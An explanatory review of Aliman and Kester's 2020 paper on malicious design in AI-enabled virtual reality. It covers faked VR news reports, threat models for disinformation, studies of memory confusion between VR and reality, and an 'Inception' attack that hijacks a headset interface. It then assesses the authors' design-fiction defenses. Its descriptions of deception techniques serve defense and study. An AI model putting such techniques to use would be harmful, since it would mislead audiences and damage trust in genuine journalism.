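# Aliman and Kester's "Malicious Design in AIVR, Falsehood and Cybersecurity-oriented Immersive Defenses" (2020)

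## What is this paper, and what problem does it address?

Virtual reality (VR) is a computer-generated environment that a person experiences from the inside, usually through a headset. *Malicious Design in AIVR, Falsehood and Cybersecurity-oriented Immersive Defenses* (2020) is a short conference paper in which Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester consider what people with bad intentions could do by combining such environments with artificial intelligence. "AIVR" is their abbreviation, and their conference's, for the overlap of the two fields. Their main example is a VR news report that someone has faked with AI to spread disinformation. They argue that researchers should think through such abuses before they occur. They propose that people from several disciplines work together on design fictions, which are stories or prototypes of possible technologies, and derive defenses from them. They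 do not expect a complete remedy, but they hope for a set of tools, including AIVR itself, that defenders keep updating.

Aliman worked in the Department of Information and Computing Sciences at Utrecht University, and Kester at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, in The Hague. Their paper is on pages 130 to 137 of the peer-reviewed proceedings of the third IEEE International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Virtual Reality, held online from 14 to 18 December 2020 with Utrecht as its nominal host. The paper is conceptual. In the abstract, Aliman and Kester report no experiment and present the faked news report as a "conceivable use case" to give a simplified illustration. The paper's claims are so best read as arguments about what to prepare for.

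Two companion papers came out within weeks and share its vocabulary. Aliman and Kester (2020), in *Facing Immersive “Post-Truth” in AIVR?*, define "immersive falsehood" as fake immersive landscapes that someone constructs deliberately for malicious ends, and ask what these would do to truth. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, set such threats in a wider catalogue of AI risks. (Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. An AI observatory, as the three use the term, is a project that records what has gone wrong with AI so that regulators and engineers can learn from it.)

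### VR, deepfakes and immersive journalism in 2020

Ivan Sutherland presented one of the first head-mounted displays in 1968, but in 2020 VR equipment had only recently become affordable for ordinary buyers. A headset replaces what its wearer sees and hears, while the wearer's body is still sitting, standing or walking in a real room. Aliman and Kester describe this as a nested situation, in which both the artificial scene and the body constrain the experience.

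Augmented reality (AR) overlays computer graphics on a view of the real surroundings. Aliman and Kester had written about AR before, but in the abstract of the 2020 paper they discuss only VR. Their argument may not apply unchanged to AR. Unlike a VR user, an AR user can check a suspicious object against the room it appears in, but a fake object may also seem somewhat more credible because the room is real.

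A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, video, audio recording or text that passes for authentic. The word first appeared on a Reddit channel in 2017, according to The Quantum Record's *Rise of Virtual Reality Tech Increases Risks of Entering AI's Third Dimension*. By 2020, criminals were already making money from deepfakes. Among the cases that Aliman and colleagues collected, a fraudster obtained about $243,000 by cloning a chief executive's voice, and a scammer obtained about $287,000 by posing as a navy admiral in deepfake video. AI-generated faces also appeared on fake social media profiles, some of which spies used to approach their targets.

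Deepfakes had also begun to enter VR. Aliman and Kester call "VR deepfakes" technically feasible as of 2020. They cite two sources from 2019: an engineering paper by Bose and Aarabi on deepfakes for virtual reality, and a report by the news outlet VICE on deepfake pornography that let users control women's virtual bodies. The components of a faked VR news report therefore already existed, though Aliman and Kester present the faked report itself as a future possibility.

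Immersive journalism is news that places its audience inside the event. A standard example is *Hunger in Los Angeles* by Nonny de la Peña, in which the viewer is standing in line at a food bank when a man there collapses into a diabetic coma. The seven minutes of sound come from a recording of the actual event. *Immersive journalism in a post-truth world* (2017), a summary of an article by the journalist Eva Domínguez, calls sound the strongest element in such work, because real recordings have a powerful emotional effect.

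That makes the format an understandable target. *Hunger in Los Angeles* depends on the audience's trust that the voices are real, and the fraud cases show that by 2020 a criminal could manufacture a convincing voice. Domínguez cautions, however, that immersive technology does not guarantee that people become absorbed in the story, so a forger with a headset scene still has to build a narrative that works. The summary of Domínguez's article also raises a worry unrelated to forgery, which immersive journalism faced before deepfakes. Where viewers can interact with a scene, journalists have to involve them without changing the facts, and too much immersion could lead viewers to lose the truth in imagination.

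### From accidents to adversaries

Work on AI safety has often concentrated on preventing accidents through ethical and careful design. Aliman and Kester start from cybersecurity, where engineers also assume that somebody wants things to go wrong. They use "malicious design" to mean building a system in order to do harm, rather than building it badly by mistake.

Repairing a flaw can be enough when the flaw is accidental, but an attacker will look for another way in. In *Error-Correction for AI Safety*, Aliman, Elands and colleagues (2020) argue that the form of future attacks depends on the attackers' creativity, which nobody can predict. They conclude that prevention will sometimes fail and that defenders also need a mechanism for correcting the damage afterwards. This argument is the background to the conference paper's modest promise of tools that people can update.

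Other researchers had already argued for assuming malice in AI and in VR separately. The AI works that Aliman and Kester cite include Pistono and Yampolskiy's 2016 work on how someone might create a malevolent AI and the 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* by Brundage and colleagues. The VR works, from 2019 and 2020, include a study of attacks on immersive systems by Casey, Baggili and Yarramreddy and a risk assessment for VR learning environments. Aliman and Kester brought the two fields together. If attackers have reason to abuse both AI and VR, it would be odd to treat the combination as a matter of careful engineering alone, and this part of the argument is hard to dispute.

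Aliman and Kester's second reason is more open to question. They regard malicious design in AIVR as a worst case from which people can learn about milder ones, so whoever works out how to defend the audience of a faked VR report may also learn how to deal with an ordinary fake video. That seems plausible for some defenses, such as teaching people how easily they can be fooled. But a person in a headset gives a scene several minutes of undivided attention, while most people see a fake photograph in passing on a phone, and a habit of doubt learned in VR may not carry over to the phone.

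### Four kinds of risk

Aliman and Kester place malicious design among the dangers of AI using a taxonomy that goes back to Yampolskiy. It classifies dangers by whether the harm comes about on purpose or by mistake, and whether the danger forms before or after the system goes into use. Aliman and colleagues label the four combinations Ia to Id, and the examples below come from their catalogue.

| | On purpose | By mistake |
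|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | **Ia:** a fraudster clones an executive's voice to obtain money | **Ic:** a face recognition system misidentifies people from groups that its training data underrepresented |
| **After deployment** | **Ib:** an attacker manipulates the input to a working medical AI so that it gives a wrong result | **Id:** a face recognition system fails because a pandemic has led people to wear masks |

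The two face recognition examples illustrate the distinction in timing. The first system was already flawed when it was released, while the second worked until conditions around it changed.

An earlier version of the scheme, in *Error-Correction for AI Safety*, had two more categories for outside causes, AI of unknown origin (Ie) and physical accidents such as a flipped bit in a computer's memory (If). The observatory paper leaves these out. It also acknowledges that the boundaries between categories are not sharp, because some cases have causes both before and after deployment, and people with different ethical views may disagree about whether a system was a mistake or an act of malice.

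Malicious design is risk Ia, which includes a VR news report faked to deceive. Deepfakes in general fit this category slightly awkwardly, because many people who misuse a face-swapping or voice-cloning program did not build it, and its developers may have had harmless purposes in mind. Risk Ib does not suit these cases either, since it covers attacks on an AI system, and here the system works as it should. Aliman and colleagues classify the criminal use of generative AI as Ia. One could argue that the dangerous thing is the particular fake, which the criminal designed from the start. Still, "malicious design" in these papers covers much that others would call misuse.

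Aliman, Elands and colleagues call Ia "drastically understudied" and agree with Yampolskiy that it is the most important problem in AI safety. They argue that Ia contains many of the other risks. A careless developer might give a powerful system the wrong objective by accident, but a malicious one can deliberately choose the worst objective, sometimes just by reversing the sign of the function that the system maximises, so that it pursues what it should avoid. A malicious designer also has full knowledge of the system and very few restrictions on what to do with it. This is a good argument about how severe the harm could be, but it provides little evidence of how often such harm occurs.

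On frequency the evidence from 2020 is thin, though it points the same way. Aliman and colleagues ran a simple keyword search of the web for articles from 2018 to 2020 and sorted what they found. Under Ia they identified five groups of malicious purposes:

- fraud and other crime, often through impersonation
- defamation, harassment and sextortion
- misinformation and disinformation
- voyeurism without consent
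- espionage and profiling

Almost all the Ib cases, by contrast, came from security researchers probing systems to protect them. So deliberate abuse of AI at the design stage already had real victims, while attacks on deployed AI were still mostly demonstrations, at least in public. A search of this kind can establish that a type of abuse exists but not how common it is, and the authors warn that cases may go unreported or unnoticed. They list applications of deepfakes to VR under voyeurism, whereas the conference paper's example belongs under disinformation. They also add a pattern outside the five groups, "automated disconcertion", their name for the confusion over what is real that the mere existence of deepfakes causes.

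The "I" in these labels stands for Type I systems. Type II systems can consciously create and understand explanatory knowledge, and Type I systems are all the rest. By this definition, humans are the only known Type II systems, and all present-day AI is Type I. The first preprint version of *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) in one place describes present-day AI systems as "Type II", but the rest of the passage shows that this is a misprint, and the published version has "Type I".

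Given this distinction, the deceiver in the conference paper is always a person who uses AI as an instrument. Aliman, Elands and colleagues hold that a Type I system cannot betray anyone, because betrayal requires an intention, and they insist that human beings remain morally responsible for the harm. The line between the types may be hard to draw, however. In *Error-Correction for AI Safety*, the test was the ability to form hypotheses about what could have happened and to ask "what if" questions. Language models now produce such questions fluently, so the distinction depends mostly on the word "consciously", for which the authors offer no agreed measure.

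### Where the paper comes from

The paper grew out of a longer project. Aliman's doctoral thesis at Utrecht, *Hybrid Cognitive-Affective Strategies for AI Safety*, dates from the same year. Utrecht University's *PhD defence* notice describes it as a theoretical and analytical work that considers intentional malice as well as unintentional failure. "Hybrid" means that the thesis studies AI together with the people who use it, and "cognitive-affective" refers to the view that human thinking always involves feeling. Aliman groups the proposed strategies under ten headings:

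1. international goals
2. education about both types of AI across disciplines
3. a feedback loop between society and technology
4. the use of emotional and social information
5. security measures, including research on ethical adversarial examples
6. virtual reality frameworks
7. a clear separation of responsibilities
8. augmented utilitarianism and ethical goal functions
9. AI self-awareness
10. research on augmenting creativity with AI

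The conference paper combines the fifth and sixth of these by treating VR as both something to secure and a means of securing it.

Aliman and Kester's interest in VR predates their interest in attackers. At the same conference a year earlier, in San Diego in December 2019, they had two papers on VR and related technologies as a testbed for the ethics of AI. One was "Extending Socio-Technological Reality for Ethics in Artificial Intelligent Systems". They wrote the other, "XR for Augmented Utilitarianism", with Peter Werkhoven, one of Aliman's thesis supervisors. XR, or extended reality, is an umbrella term for VR, AR and similar technologies.

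In a later book chapter, Aliman and Kester present augmented utilitarianism as a descriptive framework that helps people state their norms and values explicitly so that they can steer AI by them. Despite its name, it does not require anyone to maximise happiness. Finding out what people value is difficult. Large datasets record many of their choices, but these are an imperfect guide, because people choose under the influence of cognitive biases and what they choose may differ from what they would value once they had lived through it. In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), Aliman and Kester suggest letting people experience simulated outcomes in VR or AR before asking for their evaluation. For example, someone with a say in how self-driving cars should behave might go through a simulated accident from the passenger's seat before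 judging the rule that led to it.

This 2019 proposal is in tension with the 2020 paper. In the proposal, immersion corrects people's judgment by bringing them closer to what an outcome would be like, but in the 2020 paper it can corrupt their judgment for much the same reason, since a false scene also feels like their own experience. The two positions are compatible only if the person who builds the simulation is honest and competent. The 2019 proposal leaves that condition in the background, and malicious design occurs when the condition fails.

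## How could AI be used to deceive people in virtual reality?

Aliman and Kester use the term "immersive falsehood" only for scenes built with malice. Brown, Bailenson and Hancock, in *Misinformation in Virtual Reality* (2023), describe a Stanford class in which students built a moonscape and had their teachers walk around it as astronauts. When the teachers turned toward a sound behind them, they saw a warehouse with film cameras, set lights and a catering table, as if Hollywood had staged the 1969 landing. The teachers found this jarring even though it was a class project. Brown and colleagues call such an episode a "mis-experience", an encounter with false information in VR that leads to false beliefs about the real world. Their term applies whatever the maker intended, but the students' warehouse would become immersive falsehood only if someone released it to persuade people that the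 landing was a fraud.

### The faked news report as a threat model

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, so that people can discuss a particular attacker instead of danger in general. Aliman and colleagues adopt the conference paper's format, which has an entry for each of these, and fill it in for disinformation on ordinary social media. One can reconstruct a version for VR news from that model and from Aliman and Kester's companion paper. In an invented example, a VR report appears a few days before an election and places the viewer in a crowd while police officers open fire on protesters, although no such shooting happened.

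The attacker's goal might be to discredit the government or to bring angry people onto the streets. Aliman and Kester list disinformation, defamation and extortion as purposes for AI-manipulated VR news, and worry that it could also distort historical and forensic records. The goal determines how convincing the fake has to be. An attacker who wants a riot needs people to believe the report for a day or two, but planted evidence has to survive examination by experts.

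The attacker designed the forging system and so knows everything about it, which security engineers call a white-box setting. The attacker knows less about the audience (a grey-box setting), but can learn more by collecting what people publish about themselves or by tricking them into revealing it. VR might make this easier, because headset sensors record a user's movements in detail. *Deceived by Immersion* (Hadan, Choong et al., 2024) reviews research on how such data can reveal habits, mental states and emotional vulnerabilities. An attacker with access to the data could know a viewer better than someone who only posts a video, but publishing a fake report would not automatically give the attacker that access.

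The capabilities that Aliman and Kester list for ordinary disinformation include producing material that seems to confirm an existing conspiracy theory, and using bots and psychological profiling to get it to people who may act on it. They cite as a precedent the Pizzagate shooting, in which a man fired a rifle in a pizzeria because fake news had convinced him that he was saving children trapped there. The maker of a fake VR news report would also have to build a scene that holds up wherever the viewer looks, and then get people to put on a headset and open it, which may well be harder than the forgery.

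### Why VR might make deception worse

Aliman and Kester expect a fake of this kind to do more damage in a headset than on a screen, and part of their case concerns the senses. They quote Mel Slater and colleagues, who write that society assumes that "sensory experiences give ground truth" and that extended reality could break the connection between the two. People learn about most public events from someone else's account, and they know that the account may be wrong. Someone who feels that she was in the crowd when the police fired may not think of it as an account at all. (Aliman and Kester believe that people trust their senses too readily even without a headset.)

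People in VR do not usually forget where they are. Tseng, Khamis and colleagues (2022), in *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality*, note that people tend to walk around a virtual pit rather than over it, even though they consciously know there is no pit. But the viewer of a fake immersive news report can know that she is in her living room wearing a headset and still believe that the scene depicts a real shooting in another city. Knowing that the medium is artificial gives her little protection, because genuine immersive journalism is artificial in the same way.

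Aliman and Kester also consider emotion, drawing on psychologists who hold that the brain constructs every mental state from signals from the outside world, signals from inside the body, and prior knowledge. Feelings therefore influence what people perceive, and they also make people more confident that they perceive it correctly, an effect psychologists call "affective realism". In the invented example, the sights and sounds of the shooting in the headset make the viewer's heart race, and she takes her fear as a sign that the danger was real. Her prior knowledge could still protect her, but an attacker would aim the report at people who already distrust the police.

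Aliman and Kester's remaining argument is that VR deepfakes might produce durable false memories. They base this on other people's research, combining a 2019 experiment in which immersion improved recall with an argument that deepfakes may give people false memories. Bonnail, Tseng and colleagues (2023) credit Aliman with this point in *Memory Manipulations in Extended Reality*.

The inference is weaker than it looks because the 2019 experiment tested how well people remembered the positions of objects in a three-dimensional arrangement, and remembering positions well does not make anyone worse at remembering whether an event took place. The fake report could also mislead a viewer in two different ways. She might remember accurately that she saw it in a headset but wrongly trust it, or she might come to remember the shooting and forget that she saw it in a headset. Only the second is an error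 of memory, and an attacker who wants to start a riot next week does not need to cause it.

### Do people confuse VR with reality?

In 2023 Brown and colleagues knew of no research that had deliberately tested misinformation in VR. Their paper offers a framework for identifying which features of a headset might make a false claim more persuasive, but reports no experiment. They expect strong effects because people form firm convictions more quickly from direct experience than from being told something, and VR feels closer to direct experience. They also cite studies in which virtual experiences changed people's attitudes and behaviour, such as one that made climate change less abstract by giving participants the body of a dying coral. They acknowledge that hardly anyone has tested whether false information has the same effect.

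Psychologists have done more work on source confusion, in which a person remembers something but misremembers where it came from. Rubo, Messerli and Munsch, in *The human source memory system struggles to distinguish virtual reality and reality* (2021), showed 19 people a set of 30 animal figurines, each for five seconds, as a physical model on a table, a 3D model in a headset, or a 3D model on a monitor. Each round used two of the formats. Afterwards the participants looked at pictures of all the animals and indicated which format each had appeared in.

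| Formats used in the round | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Reality and monitor | 10.8% |
| Reality and VR | 16.6% |
| VR and monitor | 25.6% |

Participants confused reality with VR about 1.5 times as often as they confused it with a monitor. They were also most overconfident about their memories from VR, which would help a forger, since people have little reason to check a memory they are sure of. But they mixed up VR with the monitor more often than with reality, which suggests that they remembered VR as more like a screen than like the real world.

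The study by Rubo and colleagues was small, and they had to stop it early because of the pandemic. The participants were in their twenties and took the memory test directly after each round. Toy animals on a table convey no message, and nobody has a motive to believe that a plastic animal was real. However, the researchers told everyone to memorise the format, which viewers of a news report would not normally try to do, so confusion might be more common outside the laboratory.

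Bonnail, Frommel and colleagues (2024), in *Was it Real or Virtual?*, confirmed the confusion with newer equipment and 29 participants. They also found that participants told the two kinds of memory apart using features such as poor rendering, which marked an object as virtual. That clue will disappear as graphics improve, and Bonnail and colleagues warn that greater realism could make users more prone to memory errors. Error rates measured with present headsets may therefore be too low for later ones.

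There is less evidence of false memories in the stronger sense, where a person remembers an event that did not happen. Bonnail and colleagues (2023) cite an experiment by Segovia and Bailenson in which a virtual experience produced false memories in preschool children. They also cite work by Cuperus and colleagues, who altered VR replays of people's sports performances, which changed how the participants remembered them and how competent they felt. Preschool children are easier to deceive than adult news audiences. The altered replays are perhaps closer to what Aliman and Kester fear because they falsified something that had really happened, though this was the participants' own actions and not a public event.

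For their 2023 paper, Bonnail and colleagues held three workshops with 12 experts on extended reality and memory, who came up with 48 scenarios for manipulating memory. The paper does not test the effect, and many of the scenarios were benign. In most of those that relied on VR, people revisited a past event through a reconstruction, and someone could change the details and so overwrite the original memory. If VR can influence memory most in this way, the more worrying fake might be a doctored version of an event that the viewer attended, because she would already have a real memory that the forger could alter.

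### What happens when someone takes over a headset

Security research provides the best evidence that people in VR can miss a deception as it happens. In *Inception Attacks*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) built a malicious app that imitates the whole interface of a Meta Quest headset. The user thinks she is looking at her own home screen and opening her own apps, but everything she sees, hears and enters passes through the attacker's software.

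Yang and colleagues recruited 27 people aged 20 to 30 and told them the study was about their experience with VR apps. Three used VR every day and eight had never used it. Partway through the session, the researchers moved each participant from the real interface to the imitation. All 27 carried on and typed their institutional ID into a fake browser. Only one, a daily user, voiced any suspicion before the researchers explained what they had done.

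After the explanation, 14 participants recalled differences between the two halves of the session, such as a different cursor size, while the other 13 had noticed nothing. All but one of the 14 had put the differences down to ordinary VR glitches, and the exception was the daily user who had already been suspicious. (Heikkilä's March 2024 news story, *VR headsets can be hacked with an Inception-style attack*, reports that only ten people noticed a glitch.) Experience did not help much, and several regular users explained that they were so used to glitches and updates that they no longer took an oddity as a warning.

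Participants in the study only had to accept that a home screen was a home screen, which people do without thinking. They did not have to accept a surprising claim about the world, so the study does not show that 26 out of 27 people would believe a fake VR news report. The laboratory setting probably lowered their guard too, and the suspicious participant said he or she would likely have investigated outside a study. The attack is also hard to carry out, and Heikkilä reported that nobody had yet used it outside research.

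Web browsers display signs that help people check which site they are on. VR designers tend to leave such signs out because they spoil the immersion, and Yang and colleagues found that users have no reliable way to verify which app is producing what they see. An attacker who controlled a headset could present a forged report inside what looks like a trusted news organisation's app, and the viewer would have no reason to question its source.

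In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues forged a person's speech. Twelve participants met an interviewer's avatar in VRChat, a social platform, and answered four questions. The interviewer asked the first two live, but the researchers played recordings of the interviewer for the last two. Ten participants suspected nothing. The other two were used to talking with the interviewer every day. One became suspicious after asking for clarification and getting no answer, and the other because a response seemed too generic and indifferent.

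The example used ordinary recordings, so it did not test AI deception. Unlike the recordings, an AI system that generated replies in the interviewer's voice could have answered the request for clarification, though a close acquaintance might still have found it cold. The example also suggests that strangers are easier to impersonate than friends, and the people in a news report are nearly always strangers to the viewer.

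Other attacks exploit the limits of perception and have little to do with belief. In "redirected walking", software rotates the virtual scene by amounts too small to notice, so that a user who thinks she is walking straight follows a curve in the real room. Designers use this to make a small room seem larger. Tseng and colleagues asked eight researchers and designers to imagine how someone could turn such techniques against a user, and built two demonstration applications. In an earlier study, Casey, Baggili and Yarramreddy steered immersed users to a chosen physical location without their knowledge. The danger in all this work is a collision or a fall. These studies support the point that a person in a headset may not notice what somebody else controls, but they provide no evidence on whether she would believe a false report.

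Research on this subject is still sparse. When Hadan and colleagues searched four databases for work on manipulative design in extended reality, they found 187 candidate papers, of which only 13 dealt with both. Those 13 are mostly about interfaces that push users into buying things or giving up data, which is only loosely related to faked news.

### Would a propagandist bother with VR?

A propagandist who wanted to influence an election would have had little reason to start with VR, because ordinary text, audio and video are much easier to fake and reach far more people. Brown and colleagues write that a successful VR scene can take thousands of hours to build, because it has to look right from any position a viewer might choose, including from under a table. They put headset sales in 2022 at just under nine million and the monthly users of Meta's social VR platform at around 200,000.

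*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) also offers evidence on what propagandists choose to do with AI. It draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two places' 2024 elections. In Taiwan, the interviewees were people who track and counter propaganda, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India, they also included creators, among them political consultants and influencers. Many of those working against propaganda had expected a flood of deceptive deepfakes, but these were a small part of what they saw.

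The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people and often made their use of AI obvious, since a hidden fake carried legal and reputational risks. Interviewees in Taiwan were more concerned about attempts to make opinions look more widespread than they were. AI helped by producing many slightly different versions of one message, which are harder to detect as copies. It also helped propagandists work across languages and tailor messages to narrow groups. Daepp and colleagues conclude that the main risk comes from these efficiency gains, not from photorealism. A VR news report offers a lot of realism but very little efficiency, so on this evidence it is nearly the opposite of what propagandists have wanted.

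I think this is a strong reason to doubt that faked VR news was an urgent problem in 2020 or in 2024, but a weaker reason to dismiss it for good. People who run covert deceptions are less likely to agree to an interview than consultants who label their work, and Daepp and colleagues did not set out to interview creators in Taiwan. The cost of VR is also changing. A 360-degree video needs only one camera, although it fixes the viewer to a single spot, and Brown and colleagues expect generative AI to let people produce VR scenes on roughly the scale of social media posts.

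Not every attacker needs a large audience, either. Brown and colleagues cite research finding that misinformation makes up less than 1% of most Americans' media diets but tends to reach the people most susceptible to it. A forger who wanted to convince one official, or a few dozen people already close to violence, might think the expense worthwhile.

### Doubt without a forgery

Some of the harm that concerns Aliman and Kester does not require a successful fake. Once people know that deepfakes exist, they may mistake a real recording for a fake or a fake for a real one, or be unable to tell which it is in a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. Aliman and colleagues call this automated disconcertion. It is "automated" because, once it has begun, it keeps recurring without further action by anyone.

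Aliman and colleagues give the example of Gabon, where people came to believe that an official video of the president was a deepfake. They state that the belief was wrong and that a failed military coup was "partially grounded" in it. It is hard to judge how much the belief contributed, because Gabon was already in political unrest and the soldiers might have acted without the video. The case is better evidence that doubts about a genuine recording can become part of a dangerous situation than that they can cause one.

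This idea partly overlaps with a better-known one, the "liar's dividend". A politician filmed taking a bribe can claim that the video is a deepfake, and the public's awareness of deepfakes makes the denial more believable. The politician knows the video is real and benefits from the doubt. In Gabon, by contrast, the people who distrusted the video may have been sincere, and the president shown in it stood to lose from their distrust.

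The two ideas overlap, since Aliman and colleagues also count the deliberate mislabelling of real material as automated disconcertion. The word "automated" is awkward here, because somebody has to tell the lie. It would be more natural to say that the general doubt arises by itself and that liars can then exploit it. Aliman and colleagues describe something like this when they imagine attackers using the confusion for information warfare.

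The Gabon video was ordinary video, so extending the case to VR is an inference. Known cases of faked VR news could make audiences suspicious of honest work such as *Hunger in Los Angeles*, whose force depends on its sound being real. But people who have heard of cloned voices already have reason to be suspicious, and it is unclear how much a VR forgery would add to that suspicion.

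## How do the authors propose to build defenses, and would they work?

Aliman and Kester want defenders to begin with a kind of story called a design fiction. It puts a technology that does not yet exist into an imagined world so that people can discuss what it would do there. The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling introduced the term in his 2005 book *Shaping Things*. Loureiro-Koechlin, Córdoba-Pachón and colleagues (2022), in *Vision*, contrast design fictions with the scenarios software engineers routinely write. A scenario stays within present practical reality (a customer forgets her password), while a design fiction can also change the society she lives in.

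The audience of an immersive design fiction enters the story through a headset. In *Immersive Design Fiction* (2018), the participant becomes a character in a virtual world and tries out imagined tools. For the faked news report, the story could place an editor in the crowd as the police open fire, then in her newsroom an hour later, where she has to decide whether to publish. "Co-creation" means that people with different expertise make the story together. A security engineer, for example, may know what a forger can build but not how an editor checks a report on a busy evening.

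### From a story to a defense

In the abstract of *Malicious Design in AIVR, Falsehood and Cybersecurity-oriented Immersive Defenses*, Aliman and Kester present their procedure as a first step. One can reconstruct its outline from the abstract and from the companion papers that cite it:

1. People from several fields choose a possible abuse of AIVR.
2. They write it up as a threat model in the form of a story or prototype, which may be text, audio, video or a VR scene.
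3. They work out defenses against the attacker in the story.
4. They revise the story and the defenses as technology and attackers change.

The threat model keeps the story useful to engineers by specifying what the attacker can and cannot do. Engineers can't design a defense from a warning as general as "someone might misuse VR news." If the attacker can build a convincing street scene but cannot get into a newspaper's own app, they can at least see that the app is worth protecting.

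Working out the defenses is the least developed part of the procedure. The fullest example is in the observatory paper, where Aliman and colleagues elaborate the procedure and change it in one respect, by setting the stories in the past. They start from a real event and imagine a "downward counterfactual", a plausible way it could have turned out worse. They borrow the idea from Woo, a risk analyst who proposed it for hazards such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. For example, if a flood stops just below the top of a levee, the official record shows little damage, but an engineer who imagines another half metre of water will want a higher levee.

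### From fifteen clusters to eight

Aliman and colleagues first assigned each recorded AI incident to one of the four risk types, Ia to Id, and grouped similar incidents into clusters, 15 in all. They then went through the incidents one at a time and tried to think of a worse outcome for each, within a time limit that they set themselves. They rated the imagined harm from 1 to 5:

- 1: almost no harm
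- 2: minor harm
- 3: major harm
- 4: death
- 5: a threat to humanity's existence

Aliman and Kester kept an incident only if they could imagine a version of it that scored at least 4. They kept a cluster if it contained at least one such incident, which left eight clusters.

| Risk type | Clusters recorded | Clusters kept | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia (malicious design) | 7 | 5 | defamation and harassment; disinformation; voyeurism; research on malicious AI; automated disconcertion |
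| Ib (attacks on working AI) | 1 | 1 | research on weaknesses in deployed AI |
| Ic (design mistakes) | 6 | 1 | "automated peer pressure", social pressure that social media sustain without anyone exerting it deliberately |
| Id (failures after deployment) | 1 | 1 | AI that meets conditions its designers did not foresee |
| **Total** | **15** | **8** | |

Aliman and colleagues chose a high threshold partly because people disagree about how bad lesser harms are, while few dispute that a death is serious. They call the scale oversimplified and use it only for illustration.

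Even so, some of the exclusions are hard to understand. One of the design-mistake clusters they dropped includes inaccurate AI-aided diagnosis, even though a missed diagnosis could kill a patient. They also dropped espionage. The number eight therefore depends heavily on what a few people happened to think of in the time they had, and Aliman and colleagues do not report checking whether a second team given the same incidents would keep the same clusters.

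In the disinformation cluster, for example, the recorded cases were fairly mild. In one, which Reuters reported in 2020, someone used a fake profile with a synthetic portrait to attack an activist couple. The worse version is the social media threat model already described, in which the attacker's fakes reach conspiracy believers who are ready for violence, leading to political unrest with many deaths.

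Aliman and Kester propose several defenses for this cluster. A reputation system could rate news sources and store the ratings on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can quietly alter. Journalists could keep a public archive of the deepfakes they have exposed. Platforms could try to create spaces without bots, though Aliman and Kester concede that detecting bots may eventually become futile. They also suggest rewriting the story around each party involved, including camera manufacturers, the people a fake depicts, and the audience.

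These ideas might slow ordinary disinformation, but they do not fit the story very well. The dangerous people in it are committed believers, who are very unlikely to consult an archive kept by journalists. The authors also did not need a story involving deaths to propose a reputation system for news sources.

The method does better with the harassment cluster, where the imagined outcome is a victim's suicide. Aliman and colleagues start from that outcome and ask, from the viewpoint of an emergency team with very little time, what would have kept the harm below 4. They propose software that looks for large patterns of harassment involving shared images or video and alerts a human operator, who can ask social services to contact the victim. They mention the same kind of question for disinformation but do not work through it.

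### Why two groups?

In this version of the procedure, one group of researchers selects the clusters and a separate group writes the stories. Aliman and colleagues worry that people who have just imagined one disaster will keep returning to it. The selecting group therefore stores its imagined outcomes and hands over only the general clusters. After the writers finish, the researchers compare the two sets and add any outcome the writers missed. This step also guarantees at least one story per cluster, because the first group selects a cluster only if someone has already imagined a lethal version of it.

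The two jobs may also suit different people. Selectors turn one real incident into one worse version of it, which takes attention to detail, while writers turn one general heading into many different stories. Aliman and colleagues suggest recruiting accordingly, and cite research that associates autistic traits with the first kind of thinking and ADHD traits with the second. Separating the jobs is a sensible precaution against fixation. But the observatory paper has three authors, so the groups in its example were presumably tiny, and it doesn't compare separate groups with a single group that does both jobs.

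### Help for people who have already been fooled

Aliman and Kester expect some immersive falsehoods to get past any law or detection software, so they ask how someone can recover from an experience she didn't know was fake. They credit this question to the conference paper. *Facing Immersive "Post-Truth" in AIVR?* suggests four measures.

One proposal is to show viewers their own bodily arousal, such as a raised pulse, while they watch VR news. This is meant to make them doubt their feeling that a frightening scene must be real. But true reports such as *Hunger in Los Angeles* would also raise the pulse, so the display cannot help viewers tell true reports from false ones. It might only make them distrust journalism that moves them.

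Another measure is training in which people see VR reports of real events mixed with fakes based on plausible counterfactuals. This is the only one of the four that Aliman and Kester credit to the conference paper, and it applies design fiction most directly, since the stories that experts write to understand an attack become teaching material. (They return to VR training in *VR, Deepfakes and Epistemic Security* and Aliman and Kester, in *AI-Related Misdirection Awareness In AIVR*, develop the theme of self-questioning.)

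People could also experience the consequences of deception in VR, for example by living through a crisis like the one in Gabon. Aliman and Kester think a vivid reminder of death may make people more careful, and cite a 2017 VR experiment by Chittaro and colleagues on attitudes to risk.

The remaining measure, which they credit to the observatory paper, is to build social spaces that reward criticism. Bots, or computer-controlled characters in VR, would steer attention towards critical thinking, so that people feel social pressure to question things instead of agreeing with their group. Using bots to nudge people into thinking for themselves is a little odd, and whoever runs the bots would have to decide which criticism counts as good. Aliman and colleagues also give a more conventional precedent, citing a source that says teaching critical thinking in Finland's public schools was effective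 against disinformation.

All four measures seem better suited to preparing people for future fakes than to correcting false memories they already have. Someone who remembers a shooting that never happened may become more careful about the next report without ever reconsidering that memory. The simplest remedy would be to tell people who saw a fake that it was fake, but that requires knowing who they are.

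### Do design fictions find the right threats?

A pilot study at Lancaster University comes closest to testing design fiction as a security method, though it didn't involve VR or deepfakes. Loureiro-Koechlin and colleagues invented GeneVault, a health app that analyses users' genomes and can control medical devices. They asked four security experts to list threats to it and three science fiction enthusiasts to suggest related books and films. They then used the suggestions to write three one-page stories. In one, a GeneVault user with a health condition tries and fails to buy alcohol.

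Doctoral and master's students with software development experience then held four 20-minute discussions. They started with a plain description of GeneVault, then read one story per session, listing threats each time. They identified problems the experts had missed, such as discrimination against older people, but did not discuss flaws in the code or attacks by insiders, which the experts had listed.

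This is encouraging for Aliman and Kester, because the stories brought out social threats, and immersive falsehood is largely a social threat. The evidence is limited, though. The students always discussed the plain description first and then had another hour, so some of their new ideas may have come from the extra time. Loureiro-Koechlin and colleagues also found that writing the stories took too much work for commercial use, and making a VR scene would take far more. They recommend adding a step in which participants narrow their ideas to a short list of practical threats.

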